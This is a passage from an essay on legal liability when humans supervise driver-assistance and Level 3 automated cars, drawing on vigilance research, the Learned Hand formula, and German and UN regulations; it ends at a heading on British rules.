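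With nine or ten drivers in each group, one or two unusual people could have affected the results considerably. But surveys point the same way. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla for *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*. Users of all three said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than when driving unassisted.

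A test of mental workload in the AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* suggested that drivers new to a Level 2 system may pay more attention to their surroundings with it than without it. After six to eight weeks of practice, their attention had fallen on undemanding roads. A carmaker that tests its system only on new users could therefore conclude that drivers supervise it well and miss the later decline.

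The IIHS studies used cars from 2017 and 2020, which measured attention by whether the driver was touching or turning the wheel. Newer cars track the driver's eyes. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a hands-free Level 2 system with this kind of monitoring in a simulator in Munich. Forty-five people drove the same city commute five times over about ten days. The system worked perfectly for 22 people. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive, each time announcing this and switching off four seconds later.

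Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning. It did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barrier 50 metres past it. At 30 km/h, drivers had almost six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | System had always worked (22 drivers) | System had often reached its limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
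| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits also reacted faster. This fits the 1993 finding that people watch a machine more carefully when its reliability varies, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that a system's limits keep drivers attentive. But they ran the two halves of the experiment several months apart, and the second group trusted the system less before its first drive. Existing differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the result.

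Drivers in both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. This weakens the simple view that people look at the road less and less. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, especially in the group whose system always worked, but the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The monitoring system probably kept the total time down by warning drivers who looked away too much.

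### How long people take to take over

The avoidability calculations for Marta and Jan were based on an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on how quickly people take control from an automated car, most of which measure the time from the car's takeover request. That time depends heavily on how urgent the situation is, what the driver is doing and what form the request takes. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, takeovers in non-critical situations took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 90 km/h, the slowest driver would have covered about 640 metres in that time.

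People in no danger have no reason to hurry, so these figures do not mean that drivers need 25 seconds to avoid a van. The figures are also of limited use in judging a Level 2 driver, who may get no request to take over, just as Marta got no warning from her car.

Experiments without a takeover request are closer to her situation. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers who had been doing a visual task on a screen near the gear lever took longer to take over and left their lane more often than when they only had to watch the road. Supervising seems to slow people down even without such a task. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, drivers responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision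 with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. Most had acted proactively when driving manually. A reaction time measured in ordinary driving may therefore be too short to expect of a supervisor, even an attentive one.

The largest recent set of road data gives a more favourable picture. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged. So drivers often notice a problem, or at least something they dislike, and act on it themselves.

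Drivers often came closer to a collision just after taking over than just before. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a car needs time to slow down even if its driver does everything right.

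The recordings can't show how often drivers fail to notice a problem, because they include only cases where the driver took over. Many also came from owners who had installed openpilot, a driver assistance system, in their cars and chosen to share their data. These owners are probably more interested in the technology than the average driver, and may watch it more closely.

### What driver monitoring achieves

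A driver monitoring system is meant to detect when a driver has stopped watching the road and bring her attention back. The American road studies suggest that drivers respond readily to the system's warnings but don't always pay more attention afterward.

In the Tesla study that IIHS reported, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Autopilot then judged attention only by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, and about half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. If a driver kept ignoring the warnings, they became louder and more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

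Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while that of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they had to respond to a reminder, and nudged the wheel before it escalated. They also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings than before, so a carmaker that counted only escalations would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were improving.

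Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to fool with a nudge, but people adapt to them too. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026) discusses two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system. In it, the MIT researcher Pnina Gershon describes "check behaviors", brief glances at the road that prevent an alert without fully restoring attention. In the Texas crash, the driver was looking for navigation information on the car's screen, much as Marta was looking for a song. Gershon points out that a monitoring system cannot easily distinguish glances at such a screen that are related to driving from those that are not.

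Even a perfect camera would have to wait before giving a warning, because drivers also need to look at their mirrors and instruments. The Munich simulator followed the current UN rule and warned drivers who had looked away for five seconds. If Marta's car had done the same, it would have warned her three seconds before the collision, when the van was 75 metres ahead. She needed about 82 metres to stop, so she would still have hit Paul, at about 36 km/h instead of 90. With a warning after four seconds, she would have stopped about 18 metres short of him.

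This assumes that Marta would have understood the situation as soon as she looked up. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people who have mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain situation awareness. He wants the car to drive more cautiously as soon as it detects inattention, and to stop if the driver does not respond. That would protect Paul even if Marta reacted slowly.

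Monitoring drivers is still worthwhile. In Victor's experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and a driver who is looking at a van has at least some chance of avoiding it. But a camera cannot detect that a driver like Jan, who is looking at the van, expects the car to brake.

### Seven years between failures

Suppose Marta's car makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles (about 160,000 km) on average. At an average of 40 mph, driving that far takes 2,500 hours. If she drives for an hour a day, the car will make such a mistake about once every seven years, and she must catch it within seconds.

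No laboratory has tested failures this rare. In the three sets of results that show the vigilance decrement, signals came about 30 times an hour, or 75,000 times as often. The Volvo drivers faced their hazard after half an hour, and the Munich drivers faced their one silent failure after about two hours of driving spread over five sessions. If people monitor less carefully the longer a machine goes without failing, these experiments underestimate the problem. Koopman finds it hard to believe that anyone would be ready to brake when a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs drives through the thousandth.

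Simulators may also exaggerate the problem, because nobody can get hurt in them. The Munich participants had a tablet with games and videos within reach, and the researchers asked them to make the journey as comfortable as possible. On the other hand, they knew they were in an experiment. Glances away from the road became shorter in the fifth drive, and Nkusi and colleagues suspect that some participants expected something unusual to happen in the last session. Most of the participants were young men. The results support the conclusion that supervision gets worse under certain conditions more strongly than they support any estimate of how many drivers on real roads would miss a failure.

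If people catch a smaller share of failures as a machine gets more reliable, part of the improvement is lost. In the following example, which uses invented figures, drivers catch 90% of the original system's failures but only 30% of the more reliable version's.

| System | Failures | Share caught by drivers | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Five times as reliable | 20 | 30% | 14 |
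| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 30% | 7 |

Making the system ten times as reliable reduces uncaught failures by only 30%, and making it five times as reliable increases them by 40%. The outcome also depends on how many failures the drivers caught before the improvement. If they had caught 99 of the original 100, even the tenfold improvement would raise uncaught failures from one to seven.

The rates in the table also affect how a court might see a driver who missed a failure. Nine out of ten drivers would have caught it with the original system, but seven out of ten would have missed it with the most reliable one. Whether that should excuse a driver using the most reliable system depends on whether the law measures reasonable care by what most people do.

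### When people monitor well

People are not always poor supervisors of machines. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, list loss of situation awareness as one of automation's main pitfalls, but note that automated driving has improved it in several studies. This can happen when drivers are motivated to stay attentive, probably because not having to steer leaves them more capacity to look around. De Winter and colleagues also found little experimental evidence for the common fear that automation makes people lose their manual skills.

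A supervisor's background can help. One Tesla driver interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had monitored aircraft systems and was "always looking for it to make a mistake" even when the car drove well. This is probably the right attitude, but it is one driver's account of their own behaviour. Training does not guarantee such vigilance, as Vasquez was professionally trained and still spent about a third of her last trip looking down.

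Giving supervisors something to do may be more reliable than asking them to concentrate, as long as the task is part of driving. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering within the lane without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of 1,260 owners, suggests this could help, although owners' answers are weaker evidence than recordings of their driving. De Winter and colleagues disagreed among themselves about a stronger version, in which the driver and the machine steer together all the time. They eventually agreed that shared steering works better in moderately complex surroundings and handing control back and forth works better in simple ones.

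Deaths can also fall even when supervision is poor. Suppose Marta and her car would each miss one hazard in every 1,000 on their own. If she supervises the car and catches only 30% of its failures, together they miss 0.7 hazards in every 1,000, fewer than either would alone. The car protects people from her ordinary lapses as a driver. This depends on her making few unnecessary interventions and on the car being about as good a driver as she is.

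Rest is still the best-supported remedy. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, described in *The vigilance decrement*, people watched for signals with a 30-second interruption every five minutes. Their detection rate and speed fell much less than those of people who watched without a break. An employer can provide rest by having two supervisors take turns or by keeping shifts short, but a motorist driving alone has to pull over.

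## How much monitoring reasonable care can require

Marta cannot escape liability just by showing that most drivers would have missed the same failure. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may decide that it falls short. In 1843 an American judge ruled against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in a gale with nobody on board and hit another ship, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. To decide how much care is enough, American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, a test best known from a case about a man who had left his post.

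### The bargee who went ashore

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Its bargee, the man employed to look after it, had gone ashore the evening before. At about two in the afternoon, two men from a tug adjusted the barge's mooring lines and cast off a line that was in the tug's way. The *Anna C* and five other barges soon drifted off, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank.

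In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. The bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored him, so his absence did not reduce what the owner could recover for the collision. But if he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help. The owner would therefore have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking if it was careless to leave the barge unattended.

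The barge's owner was negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury (L).

Hand held that the owner of the *Anna C* should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night. The barge's bargee had been gone for 21 hours without a good excuse, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic where tugs were constantly moving barges. Hand did not require somebody to be on board at all times. "The barge must not be the bargee's prison", he wrote, and he found no general rule in the earlier cases. In one, the court had blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast, because he must have known that the dockers were likely to cast off his lines. In another, it had excused a man who was away for four and a half hours on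 his own business.

Applied to a car, this reasoning would require more attention at roadworks or a busy junction than on an empty motorway. That is more flexible than a duty to watch the road at all times. But while a bargee can usually tell when the harbour is busy, Marta had no particular reason to expect Paul's broken-down van on a straight main road.

### Putting a price on attention

Hand's formula needs one change before it fits a supervisor. Watching a machine does not prevent every accident, since even an attentive person misses some failures and an inattentive one catches some by luck. What matters is how much difference attention makes:

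*burden of attention < probability of a failure × increase in the chance of catching it × harm if nobody catches it*

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that attention raises a driver's chance of catching a dangerous failure by 50 percentage points, for example from 30% to 80%. An uncaught failure costs $500,000 on average, counting everything from dented bumpers to deaths. Attention costs the driver $0.25 a mile, or $10 an hour at 40 mph, in effort and in other things she could have been doing.

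Attention then saves an average of $250,000 per failure. If the car fails once every million miles, attention is worth $0.25 a mile, which is the break-even point. The formula requires the driver to pay attention only if the car fails more often than that.

In the previous section, Marta's car made one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles. At that rate, attention would be worth $2.50 a mile, ten times what it costs her. She traveled about an eighth of a mile during the eight seconds she spent looking for a song. Watching the road for that distance would have cost her about three cents and prevented 31 cents in expected harm, so she was clearly negligent under the formula.

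A jury is unlikely to do this arithmetic, nobody knows the real figures, and many people would object to weighing Marta's boredom against Paul's life in dollars. The example is still useful because it shows that a defence of inattention has to establish that failures are so rare that watching for them is a waste of effort, even though some of them kill people. It isn't enough to establish that watching is tedious or that failures are rare.

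### If attention cannot be sustained

The 50-point increase depends on the driver being able to stay attentive. The vigilance experiments suggest that many people cannot do so for long, however hard they try. If trying to pay attention throughout a long drive raises the chance of catching a failure by only five points, each attempt saves a tenth as much, and the break-even point moves to one failure every 100,000 miles.

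| Dangerous failures | Value per mile if attention adds 50 points | Value per mile if trying adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 miles | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| One per million miles | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| One per 10 million miles | $0.025 | $0.0025 |

Trying to monitor the car costs $0.25 a mile in every case. For Marta's car this is now barely worth it, and for a car that fails once every million miles it costs ten times what it saves.

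The column a court should use depends on which precaution it is considering. Paul's family would say that Marta should have left the music menu alone, which she could easily have done. They would not have to prove that she could have concentrated for two hours, though her lawyers would prefer to argue about that. If she had been looking at the road and thinking about work, the family would have to argue that she should have controlled her thoughts, and the five-point figure would be more realistic.

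The formula can also require other precautions. Suppose a 15-minute break after every hour of driving would restore the full 50 points. If Marta's time is worth $20 an hour, the breaks add 12.5 cents a mile, for a total of 37.5 cents. That total is worth spending if the car fails more than once every 670,000 miles or so, as hers does. She could also switch the system off and drive the car herself. So even if the weakness of human attention excuses a lapse in her second hour of supervision, she may still be at fault for choosing to supervise for that long.

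### The case for requiring constant attention

Defenders of the strict rule can point out that drivers don't need any of these figures to follow it. If the duty depended on a break-even point, Marta would have to know how often her car fails, and a software update could change the answer overnight. Under the strict rule, drivers know before setting off that they must always watch, and police officers and insurers know to ask after a crash whether the driver was watching.

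The rule also helps injured people. Bergmann (2026) lists three aims of liability: to compensate victims, to place costs on whoever controls, causes or benefits from a risk, and to encourage safety. Marta controlled the car and benefited from its convenience. If a court excused her because monitoring is hard, Paul's family might instead have to prove that the manufacturer's software was defective.

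However, a legislature could have the family compensated without a finding that Marta was careless, by making the owner's insurer or the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. The compensation argument is therefore strongest where no such law exists. An expert interviewed in the Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars* expects liability to shift in this direction, because nobody can foresee when a system will make a mistake.

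Deterrence is a better reason for blaming the driver, because a court that accepted a system's good record as an excuse would encourage complacency. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) describes a Swiss case from 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a signal trailer and a towing vehicle at a construction site. The driver, distracted by his phone, blamed Autopilot. The court found him grossly negligent because the site was clearly visible and he had been inattentive for at least 20 seconds. In 2007 a Munich court took a similar view of parking sensors, a much simpler device. The sensors gave no signal because of a hollow space, and the court made the driver pay for the damage because drivers must also look for themselves.

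The supervisor is also often the only person who can act in time. The engineers who wrote the braking software may deserve more blame than Marta, but none of them could have braked for Paul. If the person in the driver's seat had no duty, nobody on the scene would have been responsible for stopping the car.

Civil law also doesn't usually excuse people who find reasonable care difficult. A clumsy or forgetful driver has to meet the same standard as everyone else, and is liable for any harm that results if he falls short. A driver therefore can't usually escape liability by showing that she is personally bad at monitoring. This rule is harder to justify if almost everyone is bad at monitoring, because drivers would then be held to the standard of a "reasonable person" who hardly exists.

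### A duty nobody can perform

A rule can change what people do only if they are able to follow it. A driver can put her phone away and stop driving when she is tired, but Mackworth's experiments suggest that she cannot decide to notice everything for two hours. The threat of liability may therefore prevent many deliberate distractions but few involuntary lapses. Punishing a driver for a lapse she could not have prevented does not show other drivers how to avoid one, except perhaps by not using the system.

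Giannini and Kwik call permanent human oversight a "crude fix". They argue that it conflicts with what psychologists know about attention and with the principle that criminal law should punish only people who had control over what happened. Such oversight also often cancels the benefit of automating the task, since a driver who must watch as closely as before gains little beyond not having to steer or use the pedals.

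The term "negligence failures" refers to harm caused by AI for which no human is liable under the usual elements of negligence, such as risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness. In one version, the machine hands over control correctly and leaves enough time to act, but the supervisor fails to respond because long experience has taught them to trust it. A court could fill the gap by declaring that the supervisor should have been alert all along, but that would make the supervisor liable without explaining how they could have done better.

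Under Swiss criminal law, nobody is at fault for failing to prevent a danger after doing everything humanly possible, De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots*, a chapter on surgeons who work with robots. If a surgical robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time, the surgeon has not been negligent. De Snaijer thinks surgeons should have to check the operating plan but not every tiny movement the robot makes, because checking every movement would take superhuman attention and waste the time the robot was meant to save.

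These arguments are much stronger against a prison sentence than against an order to pay compensation, which an insurer will often cover. They are also weak in Marta's case, because she could have ignored the music menu, but they would help a driver who kept her eyes on the road for two hours and then briefly lost concentration.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operators of a complex system can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for failures they had limited control over.

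One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by switching off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began but kept the reactor running.

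Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped giving the stall warning. When a pilot began to correct the mistake by lowering the nose, the warning started again. The French investigators listed poor feedback from the aircraft and insufficient training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

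Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. No certificate covers the pilot and autopilot together, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Similarly, if the manual for Marta's car says that it might not brake for parked vehicles, the manufacturer can say that the car worked as described and only the driver failed.

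The concept has limits as a legal argument. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, although she thinks press coverage and accident reports can influence courts. Operators also do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated they had received no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's fault by the time the story came out.

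People can also easily apply the label too widely. The Air France pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds, but their instruments were confusing and they had little practice in flying by hand. Marta had eight seconds, a clear view and a working brake pedal. She was not looking, so "limited control" describes her poorly. Blaming her also need not protect the manufacturer, because a civil jury can hold both responsible.

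### Taking on a task one cannot do

If a driver falls asleep and crashes, a court can blame him for setting off, or driving on, when he knew he was tired, even though he did nothing deliberate at the moment of the crash. Lawyers call this prior fault, and it requires an earlier decision that the driver could have made differently. The expert in the Goethe-Institut interview contrasts this with a case in Aschaffenburg, Germany, where a driver who had a stroke at the wheel was not at fault because the stroke was unforeseeable.

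Swiss lawyers use *Übernahmeverschulden* to mean fault in taking on a task that one cannot handle properly. According to De Snaijer, surgeons must refuse to operate with a robot they don't know how to use, and must be able to finish the operation without it. A surgeon who cannot take over when the robot fails is at fault for having started the operation.

Prior fault suits supervisors quite well. The court can consider what Marta knew an hour earlier, when she could still have pulled over or switched the system off, and need not find that she controlled her attention in the final seconds. If her car had already warned her five times that evening to look at the road, continuing to use the system would be hard to defend. The judge who faulted the solo sailor Kai Granholm reasoned similarly. He accepted that Granholm had to sleep but thought he should have done so by day.

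The comparison with drowsiness is weakest on what the driver knows. Tired people usually notice themselves yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open. A driver whose mind has wandered may not notice until something brings it back, and an uneventful journey gives her no evidence of what she missed. A court could still hold that she should have known that long monitoring dulls attention. That expectation is reasonable for a test driver trained on the problem, but not yet for an ordinary motorist. It could become more reasonable as the danger becomes better known, as happened with lawyers and citations invented by AI.

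If hardly anyone can supervise a system for two hours, prior fault would also make too many people negligent. Everyone who uses the system on a long journey would be negligent once they passed the point at which attention fails, even though the system is legal and its manufacturer sells it for long journeys. Courts would in effect ban a common use of the product, but only case by case and after someone had been hurt. A safety driver who tells her manager that nobody can do the job for a whole shift may lose her job, so the employer's decision to set the shift deserves at least as much scrutiny as her decision to work it.

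A court also cannot rely on prior fault when a driver crashes in the first five minutes of a drive, if she was rested and had no reason to doubt her ability to stay attentive. It can judge only the lapse itself.

### When it is reasonable to rely on a machine

Another way to limit the duty is to accept that people may sometimes trust a machine, as they trust one another. German, Swiss and Austrian law have a "principle of trust", which courts developed for road traffic. A driver with right of way may assume that other drivers will give way, unless there are signs that they won't. Otherwise drivers would have to prepare constantly for each other's mistakes, and traffic would barely move.

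So far, courts have applied the principle of trust only to trust in people. De Snaijer proposes extending it to surgical robots once a competent authority has certified them as safe. Until then, a "principle of mistrust" would apply, and a surgeon using an experimental robot would have to watch it more closely. Even with a certified robot, she would have to intervene if she noticed a defect.

Kızılırmak doubts that the principle can cover machines at present. Other people follow rules and have reasons for what they do, which makes their behaviour fairly predictable. Critics of extending the principle to machines regard autonomous systems as a source of danger because nobody can yet fully predict their behaviour. It is also unclear which machines would qualify. A barrier that opens when someone scans a card is more predictable than a self-driving car, and a chatbot differs from both. A driver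 who follows a navigation device into a river in fog cannot escape liability by blaming the device, but its programmer may also be liable.

Trusting a machine also differs from trusting a person, because a person can be held liable. A driver who fails to give way is liable, for example, but a robot cannot be, so excusing a surgeon for trusting one may leave the patient with nobody to hold responsible. Certification could reduce this problem if the law made the manufacturer liable for the robot's mistakes. But certification would have to test whether people can work safely with the machine. Elish finds that this test is missing for autopilots.

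A more basic problem for Marta is that the principle could not excuse her inattention. According to *Principle of Trust*, a summary by the Austrian law firm Harlander & Partner, only people who were paying attention can invoke it. That requirement makes sense at a junction, where a driver has to be watching to notice that somebody is not going to stop. Jan could make better use of the principle because he was watching, but the court would still have to decide how long he could wait for the car to brake.

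Hand's formula suggests that a driver could reasonably stop watching altogether once the car fails so rarely that the burden of paying attention outweighs the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the invented example, this means fewer than one failure per million miles. No driver could establish this from experience. Being about 95% confident of it would require roughly three million miles without a failure, which would take Marta 200 years at 15,000 miles a year. A manufacturer can collect the same evidence from a large fleet in weeks, and a regulator can check it. Both are therefore much better placed than a driver to decide when a car no longer needs watching. British law grants drivers immunity only in cars officially authorised to drive themselves.

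## Rules that require readiness to take over instead of constant attention

Germany, the United Nations and Great Britain have written rules on what the person in the driving seat must do in a car that nobody has to watch, which engineers class as Level 3. These rules all let that person stop watching the road, and they treat a takeover request (a "transition demand" in British and UN rules) as the main signal to start again. They differ on what else, if anything, can require this, and on how quickly the person must then act.

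Suppose Marta now owns a Level 3 car. She is reading the news on the central screen while the system drives at 110 km/h on a motorway.

### Germany and "obvious circumstances"

In 2017, Germany added rules for Level 3 cars to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909). Under section 1b, Marta may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but must stay "ready to perceive" (*wahrnehmungsbereit*) so that she can take over whenever the Act requires it. She is still legally the driver and must use the system as its maker intended. For example, she may not use a motorway system on a country road, according to *Autonomes Fahren*, a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

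She must resume driving after a takeover request, or when she recognises, or must recognise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist. In May, the upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), approved an amendment that changed the Act's name for these systems but not this duty.

In both situations she must take over *unverzüglich*, which a Bundestag paper explains as "without culpable hesitation", to be judged case by case. The car must give its request with "sufficient" time in reserve, but the Act does not specify how much. Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law defined neither a timely request nor intended use. The transport ministry later assured drivers that they could rely on the system if they used it properly, as quoted in Verkehrsjurist's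 *Automatisierte Fahrfunktionen und die „bestimmungsgemäße Verwendung“ im Sinne des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes (StVG)* (2018), but this only reassures drivers who know what proper use is.

An injured person can seek compensation without waiting for these questions to be answered. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without fault, and a defect in the automation is generally no excuse. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she took reasonable care. The injured person can claim directly from the insurer. If Marta's Level 3 car had killed Paul in Germany, his family could have obtained compensation without showing that she was careless. Her conduct would still matter for her personal liability and any prosecution, and the car must record when the system was on and when it requested a takeover.

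### Obvious to whom?

"Must recognise" is a limited form of constructive knowledge. Marta is responsible only for what was obvious, not for everything a reasonable driver would have noticed. The Act doesn't specify who it must be obvious to.

Marta is allowed to turn away from the road, so "obvious" must mean obvious to somebody who is legitimately doing something else. A person reading a screen would notice a loud bang, a siren, smoke, hail on the roof or a car that brakes hard for no apparent reason. Faded lane markings are obvious only to someone looking at the road, so if Marta had to notice them, she could not use her permission to turn away.

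The requirement to stay "ready to perceive" is somewhat circular, because Marta must be alert enough to notice whatever she has a duty to notice. A court would probably have to ask which activities leave a person able to hear a siren or feel the car pull to one side. A person can do both while reading but not while asleep. Noise-cancelling headphones are a harder case, since a driver wearing them might miss the siren but would still feel the car pull.

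She also has to recognise that the system is no longer usable as intended. A hazard on the road does not establish this, because the system is meant to deal with hazards. Suppose Jan borrows the new car, looks up from his book and sees a broken-down van ahead. By the time it is obvious that the car isn't braking, he may be too close to stop. The same could happen in Marta's old car, but he was supposed to be supervising that one, whereas the law allowed him to read in the new car.

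### The UN's ten seconds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets technical conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and a United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation applies to the car, and each country sets the driver's legal duties.

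While the system is on, it must perform the whole driving task and "manage all situations including failures". The driver can use the car's screen for other things but must stay seated, belted and available to take over. The car checks availability through signs such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. It must warn a driver who has not shown at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, and must request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

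The driver must take over again when the car requests it. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before getting there if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event that it cannot handle, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The request must be visible and also audible or felt, and it must become more insistent within four seconds.

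If nobody responds, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on its hazard lights and stopping. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. At 110 km/h, Marta's car would travel 306 metres in ten seconds and another 117 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre. The car must keep driving safely during those ten seconds, and if a collision becomes imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary without waiting for her.

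The UN rule requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop, but it does not entitle the driver to use all of that time. A German driver who finishes reading an article and takes over after nine seconds may be at fault for delaying, even though the car had not yet begun to stop. The ten-second "safe harbor" that Widen and Koopman propose would protect her from civil liability during that time, which the UN rule does not.

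The regulation relies on the car when the driver falls asleep. If Marta fell asleep and her car used all the time the regulation allows, 45 seconds could pass before it requested a takeover, and at least ten more before it began to stop. It would travel about 1.7 kilometres in those 55 seconds with nobody able to take over.

### A careful driver made of numbers

The regulation requires that the system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable, based on a simulated "competent and careful human driver". The regulation does not determine who pays for a collision.

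The annex applies this to three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In one of its two models, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches its full force of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, 0.6 seconds later. On these figures, the driver would stop from 90 km/h in about 77 metres, slightly less than the 82 metres assumed for an attentive driver in Marta's original accident.

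This simulated driver is always attentive and would have stopped in about 53 metres in the Volvo experiments, where 28% of the real drivers hit an object that appeared about 60 metres ahead. A human supervisor may be unable to meet this standard consistently, which is a good reason to apply it to a machine instead. According to the annex, a machine may also be able to avoid some collisions that the simulated driver could not, so the standard is better treated as a minimum than as a target.

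The regulation separately requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed. The manual for Marta's old car warned that the car might not do this. A manufacturer cannot get approval for a Level 3 system by putting that warning in the manual and relying on the driver to brake.

### Assisted driving keeps the duty to watch

Level 2 systems come under a different regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The driver must keep watch at all times, whether or not the system signals her, and she has no grace period. She is responsible for her own carelessness, as she would be in an ordinary car.

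The car enforces this duty with warnings, but under the UN rule the first comes only after the driver has looked away for five seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, by the European road safety group ETSC, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A driver who looks away for four seconds is therefore at greater risk but has not been warned, and she could not use the lack of a warning as a defence.

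The two kinds of system are also starting to feel more alike. In January 2026, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), UN delegates endorsed rules that let an assisted car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. A proposal from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in *UN R171* (2026), would also strengthen monitoring of inattentive drivers. Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring but warned that the other changes might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

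Drivers might confuse Level 2 and Level 3 cars, since both can overtake a lorry while the driver's hands are in her lap. Reading the news meanwhile is lawful in the Level 3 car but negligent in the Level 2 car. Regulation 157 addresses one dangerous form of this confusion. It forbids a car to switch automatically from Level 3 to assisted driving when the system turns off, because the driver might not notice the change. But this rule doesn't help someone who has only driven a Level 2 car and thinks it drives itself.

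For now, more drivers are likely to be in that position than in Marta's. The Bundestag's researchers report that Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained German approval for Level 3 systems, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

### Britain's user-in-charge

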